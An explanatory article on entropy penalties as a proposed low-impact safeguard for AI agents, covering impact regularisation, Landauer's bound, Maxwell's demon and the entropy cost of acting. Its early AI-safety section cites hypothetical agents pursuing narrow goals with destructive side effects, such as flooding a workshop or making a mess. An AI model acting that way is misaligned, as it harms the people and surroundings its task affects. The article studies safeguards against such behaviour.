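# Why acting agents raise entropy, and whether AI systems can be penalised for it

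## Entropy, agents and penalties on impact

An entropy penalty is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Designers would subtract from a system's objective an amount proportional to the thermodynamic entropy that its actions produce, or to the useful energy that they consume, in the hope that the system would do its task without large side effects. The idea relies on the fact that anything that senses its surroundings, decides and acts at a finite speed turns some useful energy into heat, which raises the total entropy of the world. Very destructive actions usually take a great deal of energy, so penalising entropy appears to penalise destruction too. Judging the idea requires some knowledge of both thermodynamics and the theory of AI agents, in which several shared terms sometimes have different meanings.

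### Thermodynamic entropy and Shannon entropy

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in 1865. By his definition, a body that takes in heat ΔQ at absolute temperature T gains entropy ΔS = ΔQ/T, provided the exchange is gentle enough to be reversible. Entropy is therefore measured in joules per kelvin (J/K). Ludwig Boltzmann later related it to molecules with the formula S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the body's large-scale description (such as its volume, pressure and temperature) and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ J/K. A gas that fills a room has higher entropy than the same gas squeezed into one corner because its molecules can be arranged in far more ways.

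Boltzmann's formula treats all arrangements as equally likely. When they are not, physicists use the more general expression S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of arrangement i. It reduces to Boltzmann's formula when every pᵢ equals 1/W. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, derived the same expression as a measure of uncertainty about a message. Information theorists drop the constant k and usually take logarithms to base two, which gives entropy in bits; natural logarithms give nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *The Physics of Information* (2007) gives the example of a DNA molecule with 10 billion base pairs. Each pair can take one of four forms and so holds two bits, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁰ bits if the pairs are independent.

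Shannon entropy applies to any probability distribution, whether over messages, coin tosses or election results. Thermodynamic entropy is the case where the distribution is over the microscopic states of a physical system, and Boltzmann's constant, k, converts the result into joules per kelvin. The biophysics paper *Measuring the entropy of a neuron cell from its membrane current signal* (2025) uses one formula for both, setting the constant to either Boltzmann's value or 1. Bédard, Berthelette and colleagues (2024) argue in *Temperature as Joules per Bit* that the joule per kelvin hides what entropy is, and propose measuring entropy in bits and temperature in joules per bit.

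In either unit, the entropy of stored information is tiny compared with the entropy of heat. One bit is k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ J/K, so the whole DNA sequence has roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³ J/K. Releasing a single joule of heat into a room adds about 0.003 J/K, which is about eighteen billion times as much.

Counting arrangements also requires deciding which ones to treat as the same for the purpose at hand. Physicists call this grouping of microscopic states coarse-graining. For example, describing a gas by its volume and temperature puts an enormous number of molecular configurations into one class, and W is the size of that class.

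### The entropy balance

A heat bath is a body so large that its temperature hardly changes when it absorbs or releases heat, such as a lake or the air around a machine. The combined entropy of a system and its heat bath cannot decrease, which is how *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories* (2025) states the second law of thermodynamics for this setting. The system alone can lose entropy, as water does when it freezes, if the bath gains at least as much.

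It helps to keep the accounts for the system by itself:

dS/dt = (entropy flow across the boundary) + (entropy production), with entropy production ≥ 0.

Van den Broeck and Esposito (2014), in *Ensemble and Trajectory Thermodynamics*, derive this balance for a small system that exchanges energy and particles with one bath at temperature T. The flow is the rate at which heat enters the system divided by T, and it can have either sign. Entropy production is the entropy that irreversible processes create, and it is never negative. To prove this, they treat the system as hopping at random among its states. If hops between two states occur at rate a in one direction and rate b in the other, the pair contributes k(a − b) ln(a/b) to entropy production. The factors (a − b) and ln(a/b) are both positive if a exceeds b and both negative if b exceeds a, so the contribution is never negative, and it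 is zero only when a = b. At equilibrium the two rates are equal for every pair, so production stops. A process slow enough to stay at equilibrium throughout would also produce no entropy, but it would take forever. The law holds for averages. In a single run of a molecule-sized system, chance can make the production briefly negative, but this is negligible for anything as large as a laptop.

When an electric heater turns 1 kJ of electricity into heat in a room at 293 K (20 °C), the electrical energy arrives as work, which carries no entropy. The heater ends in the state it started in, so its own entropy is unchanged. But the heat leaving it carries 1000 J ÷ 293 K ≈ 3.4 J/K of entropy into the room, so the heater must have produced that entropy. Nothing else loses entropy to offset the room's gain.

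If the same 1 kJ then leaks through a wall to the outdoors at 273 K, the room loses 3.41 J/K of entropy and the outdoors gains 3.66 J/K, so the leak produces 0.25 J/K. This moves as much energy as the heater did but produces about a fourteenth of the entropy, so a penalty per joule of energy moved is not equivalent to one per J/K of entropy produced.

The heater did use up free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still be turned into work in given surroundings. For a system that exchanges only heat with a bath at temperature T, the free energy is F = E − TS, where E is the system's energy and S its entropy. The derivation by Van den Broeck and Esposito links free energy to the balance by showing that the work put into a system, minus the free energy it gains, equals T times the entropy produced. So each joule per kelvin of entropy produced in a room at 293 K destroys 293 J of possible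 work. For the heater, the loss is the full 1 kJ. The electricity could have lifted a 100 kg load by about a metre, but the same energy as heat at room temperature cannot lift anything. When people speak of consuming energy, they nearly always mean free energy, since energy itself is conserved.

A system out of equilibrium with its surroundings, such as a charged battery or a hot cup of tea, has more free energy than it would at equilibrium. The excess equals kT times the relative entropy, in nats, between the system's actual distribution over states and its equilibrium distribution. (Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The excess is also the most work that anyone can extract from the system by letting it run down to equilibrium.

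Coarse-graining also affects these accounts. *Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining* (2011) splits entropy production into a part from transitions between classes of states and an average of the production within each class. If the states within every class are in equilibrium with one another, the second part is zero and the coarse description gives the correct total. Otherwise, an observer who sees only the classes misses some of the production. Much recent work in the field, including *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories*, is therefore aimed at finding bounds on entropy production that hold when an experimenter cannot resolve the finer states.

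### Penalties on impact

In AI theory, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve an objective. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action based on what it has observed. Theorists often write the objective as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome.

In a 2016 talk at Stanford, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the example of a robot filling a cauldron to show how a harmless-looking utility function can go wrong. The robot's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This function leaves out everything else people care about, such as whether the workshop floods. It also gives the robot no reason to stop, because adding another bucket of water can always slightly raise the probability that the cauldron is full. MIRI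 published an abridged version of the talk as *AI Alignment*. In a tamer example from *Impact Regularization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, an agent that earns more reward the sooner it crosses a room will make a huge mess as it sprints to the other side.

Designers could try to list everything the agent must leave alone, but the list would have to grow with the agent's abilities. An impact penalty is an attempt to avoid the list by charging the agent for changing the world at all. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

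U = u − μR

The agent maximises U = u − μR, where u represents the task, R measures the agent's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact weighs against the task. Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have an upper limit that is not too hard to approach, while R has none. Without a limit on u, the agent could always accept a larger penalty in exchange for a larger gain.

Suppose that R is the entropy produced in J/K, that u runs from 0 to 1, and that μ is 0.1 per J/K. The agent then incurs a penalty of 0.34 for running the heater for its 1 kJ. If doing nothing would give it a total of zero, no plan that produces more than 10 J/K is worth carrying out, however well it does the task. The size of μ therefore determines which plans are worthwhile, and nobody knows in advance what it should be. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lowering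 it until the agent becomes useful. They doubt that this is safe, since a single reduction might take the agent straight from doing nothing to being dangerous.

Measuring impact also requires a baseline, the course of events with which the agent's effects are compared. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Other proposals keep the agent switched on and compare its behaviour with a null action, which the designers define as doing nothing. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, as does the boundary drawn around whatever the penalty measures.

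*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* defines its penalty R statistically. Armstrong and Levinstein coarse-grain worlds by describing each with millions or billions of varied quantities (the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange) and treating worlds that agree on all of them as the same. One version of R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any class of matching worlds. They deliberately leave out the AI's own electricity consumption because it directly reveals whether the machine is running, though they would allow a whole county's consumption if the AI's share were too small to detect against the noise. A penalty on energy or entropy would count the AI's own consumption, which they exclude.

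### From disturbed variables to entropy

The physical version of the penalty came out of a discussion of Yudkowsky's talk. He had begun with a simple measure of impact, in which the agent models the world as a network of causally linked variables and the penalty counts how many of them an action disturbs. This works while the agent's model is crude. Once the agent learns Newton's law of gravitation, it finds that every particle it moves pulls on every other particle within reach of its influence. Yudkowsky remarked that his own hand was accelerating the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. Every action then carries the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which action the agent chooses.

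Yudkowsky's next candidate measures how far things move. For each variable i in the agent's model, let xᵢᵃ be its value if the agent takes action a, and xᵢ^Ø its value if the agent takes the null action Ø. The penalty is the sum of the distances between these values, Σ ‖xᵢᵃ − xᵢ^Ø‖. If the variables are the positions of particles, the penalty is the total displacement the agent causes, and the tug on the moon adds almost nothing to it. *low impact*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out the proposal's assumptions. The distance has to make sense in any model the agent might adopt, so that the penalty still works if the agent switches from modelling atoms to modelling quarks or quantum fields. Somebody also has to specify which policy counts as doing nothing. Yudkowsky offered the particle-distance penalty to his audience as an exercise in finding faults, and named several himself.

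In *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, a June 2022 LessWrong thread about artificial general intelligence (AGI), one commenter brought up Yudkowsky's penalty and agreed that it looked vulnerable. The commenter suggested "a more physical one" that would penalise the agent for the additional energy its actions consumed or the additional entropy they created. The commenter thought this would not have quite the same weaknesses and would hold up better against highly destructive plans, because these typically consume a lot of energy. Someone replied that it was a good idea but raised objections, chiefly that an agent could rearrange the world drastically without producing much entropy.

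Part of the appeal is that nobody has to invent a metric. Entropy already has a unit and a long history of measurement, whereas particle distance requires a rule for comparing outcomes in every conceivable model of the world. The commenter's two versions can differ, depending on what "energy consumed" means. If it means free energy destroyed, then in surroundings at a single temperature T it equals T times the entropy produced, so the two penalties differ only by a constant factor. If it means energy drawn from the socket, an agent that charges a battery with no losses has consumed a lot of energy but produced no entropy.

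Other work on AI safety uses the word "entropy" for something unrelated to heat. In *The Second Law of Intelligence*, Fadli (2025) defines "ethical entropy" as the Shannon entropy of a probability distribution over the goals an AI system might be pursuing. A system with 90 per cent of its probability on one goal and the rest on a single alternative scores about 0.33 nats. The "temperature" in Fadli's equations stands for the noise in a training process, though he maintains that the analogy with thermodynamics is more than a metaphor. A system could score zero however much heat its processors gave off. From here on, "entropy" without a qualifier means the physical quantity, measured in joules per kelvin, which is the one the 2022 proposal would penalise.

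The proposal faces two questions. Can anyone define the penalty precisely enough for an agent to calculate it for the plans it is considering? If so, would the penalty be large for harmful plans and small for the ones people want?

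## The entropy cost of measuring, remembering and erasing

An entropy penalty restrains an agent only if the agent cannot get things done without producing entropy. Most physicists think an agent could not avoid producing entropy even if it knew how every molecule in a room was moving. It seems that such an agent could sort the fast molecules from the slow ones and run an engine on the temperature difference, turning the room's heat into work and lowering total entropy. After more than 150 years, physicists still disagree about which step of this process would fail.

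### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

James Clerk Maxwell described the sorting in 1867, in a letter to his fellow physicist Peter Guthrie Tait. Two vessels of gas, A and B, share a wall with a hole in it, and a tiny being opens and closes the hole with a weightless slide. The being lets slow molecules through from A to B and fast ones from B to A. A becomes hotter and B colder, although the being has done no work on the gas. Maxwell concluded that the second law is only statistical, and that people cannot break it because they cannot handle molecules one at a time, "not being clever enough". *Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2026) quotes the letter and traces the argument that followed.

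In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced Maxwell's demon to one molecule and one yes-or-no fact, which made it possible to calculate how much work a piece of information can yield. His engine is a box that contains a single molecule and touches a heat bath at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, trapping the molecule in one half, and finds out which half it is in. It then attaches a weight to the partition so that the bouncing molecule pushes the partition to the far end of the box and lifts the weight. The demon then removes the partition, and the molecule can move through the whole box again.

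A gas of one molecule in a volume V has pressure kT/V. The work it does as it expands from half the box to the whole is therefore

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

The work is powered by heat from the bath, which replaces the energy the molecule loses by pushing. At the end of the cycle, the box is back in its original state, the weight is higher, and the bath has lost k ln 2 of entropy, equivalent to one bit. The work is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K, and the demon can repeat the cycle any number of times.

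The demon has to know which side the molecule is on because that determines which way the weight must pull. A demon that guessed would be wrong half the time and would gain nothing on average.

### Landauer's bound

To use what it has found out, the demon needs a memory, some part of it that ends up in one state for "left" and another for "right". It has to clear that memory before reusing it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that clearing a memory must raise the entropy of its surroundings by some minimum amount.

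The derivation needs only the entropy balance. Suppose a memory in contact with a heat bath is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, so its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, reduces its entropy to zero. The combined entropy of the memory and the bath cannot fall, so the bath's entropy must rise by at least k ln 2, which requires at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit, the same as the work Szilard's engine yields. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto extend the bound to unreliable resets in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). If a reset succeeds with probability p, the minimum heat is kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], or only 0.19 kT at 80 per cent success.

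Landauer's argument covers every logically irreversible operation, meaning one whose output does not uniquely determine its input. An AND gate is an example, since an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. If the gate takes two random bits and keeps only its output, the entropy of the stored data falls from 2 bits to 0.81 bits, so the gate must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

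Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett applied this to the demon in 1982. He argued that recording "left" or "right" in a blank memory need not use any work, because it overwrites nothing and the demon could undo it. The demon could also clear the record without using work by running the recording step backwards, as long as the molecule was still in the half where it had been found. But once the molecule has pushed the partition aside, it could be anywhere, and the record no longer indicates where it is. The demon then has to erase the record, which uses up all the work it gained.

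Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, distinguishes resetting a random bit from resetting one that a program computed from known inputs, as most bits in a computer are. Resetting a random bit slowly enough produces no entropy, because the memory loses k ln 2 while the bath gains k ln 2. A computed bit has no entropy to lose, but an ordinary reset still adds k ln 2 to the bath, so it produces entropy. A penalty on heat would treat the two resets alike, while a penalty on entropy production would apply only to the second.

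### Reversible computing

If only logically irreversible operations have to give off heat, a computer could save energy by avoiding them. Bennett showed in 1973 that any deterministic computation can be done this way if the computer keeps a copy of its input. The computer runs the program and stores every intermediate result. It copies the answer into a blank register, then runs the program backwards, which returns each intermediate result to a blank and leaves only the input and the answer. According to Bennett, the whole procedure need not take much more time or memory than the original program.

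Hardware can still dissipate energy as it moves from one step to the next. In a machine that advances through random thermal motion, the heat per step is proportional to the force driving it forward, so the heat approaches zero only as the machine slows to a stop. A computer made of frictionless colliding balls could run at full speed without dissipating energy, but only if it were perfectly isolated from outside noise. Real hardware also makes errors, and Bennett described the study of the thermodynamics of correcting them as still at an early stage.

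Input is the larger problem for an agent, because Bennett's method clears only what the computer can recompute from its saved input. An agent in unpredictable surroundings constantly takes in new random bits, which it must either keep or erase. Blank memory would postpone that choice, and a demon could run Szilard's engine until the memory was full. But a blank terabyte drive (8 × 10¹² bits) would yield only 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ J of work at 300 K.

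### The second law with feedback

Szilard's demon never makes a mistake, but real sensors do. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, give a version of the second law for any system that someone measures and then acts on:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT I

Here W is the work extracted, −ΔF is the drop in the system's free energy, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the system's state and the measurement result. Mutual information measures how much knowing the result reduces uncertainty about the state. With no measurement, I is zero and the formula is the ordinary second law. Szilard's engine ends its cycle with the same free energy it started with, and a perfect measurement gives ln 2 nats, so the limit is kT ln 2. *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control* (2007) notes that the engine reaches this limit. If the sensor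 gives the wrong half 10 per cent of the time, I falls to 0.37 nats and the limit to 0.37 kT, a little over half as much.

The derivation for quantum systems assumes, among other things, that the feedback step is reversible. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) derives more general limits without these assumptions.

Most agents sense and act repeatedly, and their actions influence what they sense next. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, study the maximum rate at which such an agent can extract work from its environment. Earlier research dealt with agents that read a series of symbols they could not influence. The most efficient of those agents remember everything that helps them predict the next symbol. Fiderer and colleagues find that when actions affect later observations, an efficient agent must generally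 forget some of what would help it predict.

### Laboratory tests

Landauer's bound went untested for about fifty years because no instrument could detect so little heat. Experimenters then learned to calculate the heat from a particle's path and the forces on it. Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012. Their memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam switched between two spots 10,000 times a second, creating two wells where the bead could settle. The left well represented 0 and the right well 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. Half the runs started in the left well and half in the right, and the procedure was the same for both.

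Slower erasures gave off less heat. A ten-second erasure gave off about twice the bound, and the excess shrank in inverse proportion to the duration. The fitted curve levels off at 0.72 kT for infinitely slow erasures, close to the predicted kT ln 2 (about 0.69 kT). Some individual runs gave off less heat than the bound, which is possible because the bound applies only to the average. The bead sometimes ended up in the wrong well, and Bérut and colleagues averaged only over the successful runs, which is a weakness of the experiment.

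Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, and a computer set the voltages on nearby electrodes to push the particle as if it were in a double well. Because the wells existed only in software, the barrier between them could be as high as needed. The work required to erase a bit, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells to one side, so the particle ended up in either well at random. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, consistent with zero, so the work in the first experiment went into erasing the bit rather than manipulating the particle.

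These figures include only the work done on the particle. The 5-milliwatt laser that lit it emitted about 0.075 J over a 15-second cycle, more than 10¹⁹ times the work of erasure. The camera and the computer used additional energy.

*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that tested the idea behind reversible computing by moving electric charge through a resistor. Moving the charge without erasing known information dissipated far less energy than kT ln 2.

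Szilard's engine also works in practice. Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, built one from two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 K, with one extra electron that could hop between them. A detector showed which island the electron was on, and a rapid change of voltage trapped it there. The experimenters then slowly returned the voltage to its starting value, and the electron absorbed heat from its surroundings as it began to hop again. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine yielded an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 of work per cycle, or about 0.9 kT ln 2 in cycles where the feedback worked. Without the measurement, half the cycles would have gone wrong and the engine would have consumed 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle.

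Computers operate far above Landauer's bound. Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energy in 2014 at about 1,000 kT, or roughly 1,400 times the bound. Fiderer and colleagues remark that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, decode genetic instructions within a factor of ten of the bound, far more efficiently than even the most advanced supercomputers. A chip that gives off 30 W at 300 K could erase about 10²² bits per second if it worked at the bound. The heat from a real processor therefore depends mainly on its engineering, and a penalty on that heat would be a very poor measure of how much information the program erases.

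### Does measuring or erasing pay?

Readers have usually taken Szilard to attribute the demon's failure to measurement, although Bennett points out that the calculations at the end of Szilard's paper place the entropy increase in the resetting step. In 1951 Léon Brillouin proposed a mechanism by which measurement would raise entropy. A gas and its container glow at the same temperature, so the demon cannot see a molecule without a lamp. The lamp's photons need much more energy than kT to stand out from the background, and absorbing one adds more entropy than the sorting removes. Bennett replied that this increase comes from using light and that other detectors could avoid it. Most physicists have accepted his account, in which the compensating entropy increase comes from erasure.

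The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that Bennett's detector would fail. Its keel is so delicately balanced that a single molecule can tip it, so the molecule's repeated impacts would rock it wildly. They also argue that if the demon obeys the second law, nobody needs Landauer's principle to explain its failure, and if it does not, no principle about information can stop it. Bennett accepts much of this, but he defends Landauer's principle as a way to explain where the demon goes wrong and to correct the common belief that every measurement or copy must dissipate about kT of energy.

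Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, argues that measurement raises entropy even before the demon looks. A real molecule is a quantum object that spreads across the whole box until something confines it. The partition confines it to one half, so Kastner counts inserting the partition as the measurement. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, halving the spread in position doubles the minimum spread in momentum. Kastner identifies the molecule's thermodynamic entropy with the entropy of its momentum distribution, which is (k/2) ln(2πeσ²) for a bell curve of width σ. Doubling σ adds k ln 2.

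This calculation leaves position out of the entropy, on the ground that Clausius defined entropy by heat and temperature alone. Entropy is usually calculated with position included, so confining a gas to half its volume lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The calculation also starts from the smallest momentum spread the uncertainty principle allows. At 300 K, a nitrogen molecule in a box one micrometre wide has a thermal momentum spread about 260,000 times that minimum, so doubling the minimum would barely change the total. The argument is therefore weak for the room-temperature gas Kastner has in mind.

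Kastner also denies that the demon has to erase anything. It could sweep a piston across its memory from left to right after every cycle, which would leave the memory's own molecule on the right wherever it had started. Traces of the old record might survive elsewhere, but they would not stop the demon from continuing. Bennett had already answered a similar proposal from Earman and Norton, in which the demon follows one routine if it finds the molecule on the left and another if it finds it on the right. Each routine alone is reversible, but both lead back to the same first instruction. The demon's state then no longer shows which routine it followed, so the step is logically irreversible and has the same thermodynamic effect as erasure.

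Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, rejects Landauer's and Bennett's reliance on information but derives the same minimum entropy increase, k ln 2, for a reset that leaves no trace of the old record anywhere. The final state must have room for the microscopic arrangements of both starting states, which means at least twice as many as either had. Norton adds a larger entropy increase required to complete any process at this scale. He finds no k ln 2 minimum for a reset that leaves a trace in the surroundings. On Bennett's accounting, though, a demon that relies on traces has only moved its random records, and their entropy, from its memory to its surroundings.

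Abramsky and Horsman (2015), in *DEMONIC programming*, treated the operations on Szilard's box as commands in a small programming language, so anyone who proposes a cycle must specify what each command does in every possible state. They proved that no program made of these commands can return the box to its starting state with a net gain of work, and that erasing a bit requires kT ln 2 of work. Norton had once proposed a reset that requires no work, but it cannot be built from these commands, and adding it to the language would make a perpetual-motion program possible. The proof applies to an idealised box, so it shows what follows from the usual assumptions but not that real molecules satisfy them.

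Part of the disagreement is over whether to count preparing a blank memory as part of measurement. *The Minimal Work Cost of Information Processing* (2012) finds that measurement requires work if this preparation is counted, and none if the memory is already blank. Bédard and colleagues attribute the work to erasure, but acknowledge that this does not rule out measurement requiring work too.

Sagawa and Ueda show that measuring and erasing together take at least kT I of work, however that work is split between the two steps. Under their second law with feedback, the demon can extract at most kT I more work than the drop in free energy. This extra work can't exceed the work of measuring and erasing, so the ordinary second law applies to the system and demon combined. Over a full cycle the free energy does not change, so the demon gains no net work.

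Their example is a memory made of one molecule in a box with an off-centre partition. The memory reads 0 when the molecule is in the larger part, which is four fifths of the box, and 1 when it is in the smaller part. Recording a 0 takes no work, because the memory starts in that state. Recording a 1 takes kT ln 4 of work, because the molecule must be squeezed into a quarter of its former space. If both results are equally likely, measuring takes kT ln 2 of work on average and erasing takes none. With the partition in the middle, measuring takes no work and erasing takes kT ln 2.

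## The entropy cost of choosing and completing an action

Besides measuring and erasing, an agent has to choose one of several actions and carry it out, usually within a certain time and to a certain accuracy. Physicists have proposed a minimum entropy production for each of these requirements. Some of these minimums have been proved under stated conditions, while others depend on premises that may not hold.

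### Choosing

In *Agency in Physics* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli argues that entropy has to rise whenever an agent makes a choice. For him, something counts as an agent when a description leaves out the causes of its behaviour. In a textbook explanation of how compressing a gas warms it, for example, whatever pushes the piston is an agent, whether it is a hand or the wind. A person deciding whether to open a door is an agent in a stronger sense, because the physical causes of the decision are too complex for anyone to reconstruct. Many microscopic histories fit the same large-scale past, so that past can lead to several different large-scale futures.

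When an agent picks one of N alternatives, anyone who sees the result gains log₂ N bits of information. Rovelli asks where this information comes from, and why choices affect the future but not the past. The microscopic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so he looks for the answer in the second law of thermodynamics.

In his model, the agent is a warm body at temperature Tₐ, and the world is a cooler body at temperature T_w, divided into N pieces. Every so often the agent touches one piece at random and passes it some heat, Q. That piece stays warmer than the others until the heat spreads, so measuring the pieces before then shows which one the agent touched. The agent has to cool slowly enough to stay warm through many contacts, and the pieces have to return to a common temperature between contacts. These conditions are enough for a system to select one of N outcomes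 and leave a trace afterwards.

Each contact produces entropy of

ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/Tₐ.

Rovelli requires the information in a choice among N alternatives to be less than the entropy produced, or k ln N < ΔS in joules per kelvin. Suppose the agent is at 310 K and the world at 300 K. Each joule of heat that passes between them produces about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ J/K of entropy, so choosing between two alternatives takes at least 9 × 10⁻²⁰ J of heat, or about 21 kT. Choosing among a million takes about twenty times as much. If the two temperatures are equal, ΔS is zero and the agent cannot choose.

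The bound assumes that choosing is irreversible and that "information must come from somewhere", but Rovelli derives neither premise. He does give a physical reason for the case of two alternatives: the agent needs enough spare thermal energy to stand out above the random thermal energy of the world. That is a good reason to expect a cost when the agent signals its choice by warming something, but it does not show that every choice needs a flow of heat.

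Szilard's engine seems to be a counterexample. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, discusses a version with n compartments instead of two, in which a device records where the molecule is and uses the record to extract work. If the compartments are equal, the surroundings lose k ln n of entropy, and the record gains k ln n because it could now hold any of n values. The device has selected and recorded one of n outcomes, yet in the ideal slow limit total entropy has not changed. (Kastner, who holds that inserting a partition raises entropy, would disagree.)

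Rovelli also makes an exception for choices that large-scale variables already determine, in which he finds no entropy production. His example is a chess computer, which picks its move by following rules. Someone who knew the program and the position could work out the move in advance, so seeing it would add no information. The same is true of a program that varies its output with pseudo-random numbers, since these follow from a stored starting value. The processor still gives off heat as it works out the move, but that heat comes from switching its circuits. Rovelli's bound is therefore a poor basis for the claim that every AI system must raise entropy, and the entropy produced by carrying out an action is a better one.

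### Completing

Molecules never stop moving, so a process on their scale can undo itself. A gas that has spread through a box can, very rarely, gather again in its original corner, and a particle that has fallen into an energy well can be knocked out of it. Norton argues that only an increase in entropy protects against this. He assumes that the probability of finding a system in a given large-scale state is proportional to the number of microscopic arrangements in that state. Boltzmann's formula then gives the entropy that a process must create:

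ΔS = k ln(P_fin/P_init)

P_fin is the probability that the process is complete, and P_init is the probability that a fluctuation has returned it to the start. Making P_fin 20 times P_init requires creating k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k, which is more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. If erasing a bit created only k ln 2 of entropy, the bit would at any moment be only twice as likely to be erased as to have returned to its initial state.

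Myrvold and Norton (2023), in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, point out that each step of a process creates this entropy separately, regardless of what the step computes. A hundred steps, each with 20-to-1 odds of completion, would create about 300k of entropy even if none of them erased anything. On Landauer's approach, however, the minimum depends on the logic of the operation, not the number of steps.

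*The importance of thermodynamics for molecular systems* (Ouldridge, 2017) gives the standard formula in terms of free energy. At equilibrium, a molecular system is e^(ΔF/kT) times as likely to be in one state as in another whose free energy is higher by ΔF. The odds rise so steeply that the entropy required hardly matters outside the molecular world. Odds of a million to one require an entropy increase of 14k, and an increase of 100k, which is only about 10⁻²¹ J/K, gives odds of about 10⁴³ to one.

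Myrvold replied to earlier versions of Norton's argument with the example of a charged particle in a box that touches a heat bath, where an electric field pushes the particle to the left. Strengthening the field can bring the probability that the particle is on the left as close to 1 as desired. This takes work, but weakening the field again returns work. If the field changes slowly enough compared with the time the particle needs to reach equilibrium, the average work recovered can be arbitrarily close to the work put in. The high probability then comes from recoverable free energy stored in the particle and field, which doesn't have to be turned into entropy.

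Myrvold's result is about averages, so it applies even though the particle fluctuates wildly throughout. He quotes Szilard's comparison of nature to a casino, where a gambler can win occasionally but no betting system guarantees a profit. The field may fluctuate too, as long as its fluctuations are independent of the particle's state.

In their joint statement, Myrvold and Norton agree that their results are compatible. Norton counts the entropy created by whatever changes the field, and Myrvold leaves it out. Turning up a field is a physical process that fluctuations could reverse. Likewise, a heat bath warms up only if something warmer heats it, and the temperature difference must be large enough to stop the heat from flowing back. Myrvold does not commit himself to Norton's conclusion about the whole arrangement.

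The device that turns up the field is usually part of the agent itself, such as a motor or a controller, so Norton's way of counting is the one that applies to the agent as a whole.

### Acting quickly

Myrvold's process approaches zero entropy production only if there is no limit on how long it takes, because moving something the same distance faster produces more heat through friction. Dragging an object through a fluid at speed v requires a force γv, where γ is the drag coefficient. Moving it a distance d in time t therefore requires work of γd²/t, which all becomes heat. Moving a bead two micrometres across, like the one Bérut and colleagues used to test Landauer's bound, one micrometre through water requires about 5 kT of work if the move lasts one second and 0.5 kT if it lasts ten.

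The same relation holds for many other slow processes. Machta (2015), in *A dissipation bound for thermodynamic control*, cites a general result by David Sivak and Gavin Crooks that the minimum entropy production is a squared distance divided by the time allowed. The distance is between the starting and final settings of whatever the experimenter controls, and it is longer where the system adjusts slowly.

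When Bérut and colleagues erased a bit quickly, the extra heat they measured followed the same rule. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) confirms that the minimum entropy production follows it too, and gives bounds proportional to how widely the bit's initial microscopic state varies. According to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), the rule also holds for quantum systems, where quantum coherence adds further heat. Practical computers operate far above Landauer's bound partly because they need to erase quickly, according to *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022).

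Slowing down does not always reduce heat. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which heat rose in proportion to the duration, as expected of a circuit that draws current the whole time it is on. If a machine uses power P just to stay on and friction adds heat a/t over a duration t, where a is a constant, the total heat is Pt + a/t. This is smallest at t = √(a/P), and going slower than that increases it.

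### Machines that drive themselves

The results on slow processes mostly assume that something outside the system moves the controls. *Optimal Control in Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2022) warns that this assumption does not accurately describe autonomous machines, whose parts all influence one another. Machta makes the same point about experiments that pull on DNA with a laser. They seem to confirm that a slow enough process dissipates nothing because they leave out the laser's own enormous dissipation.

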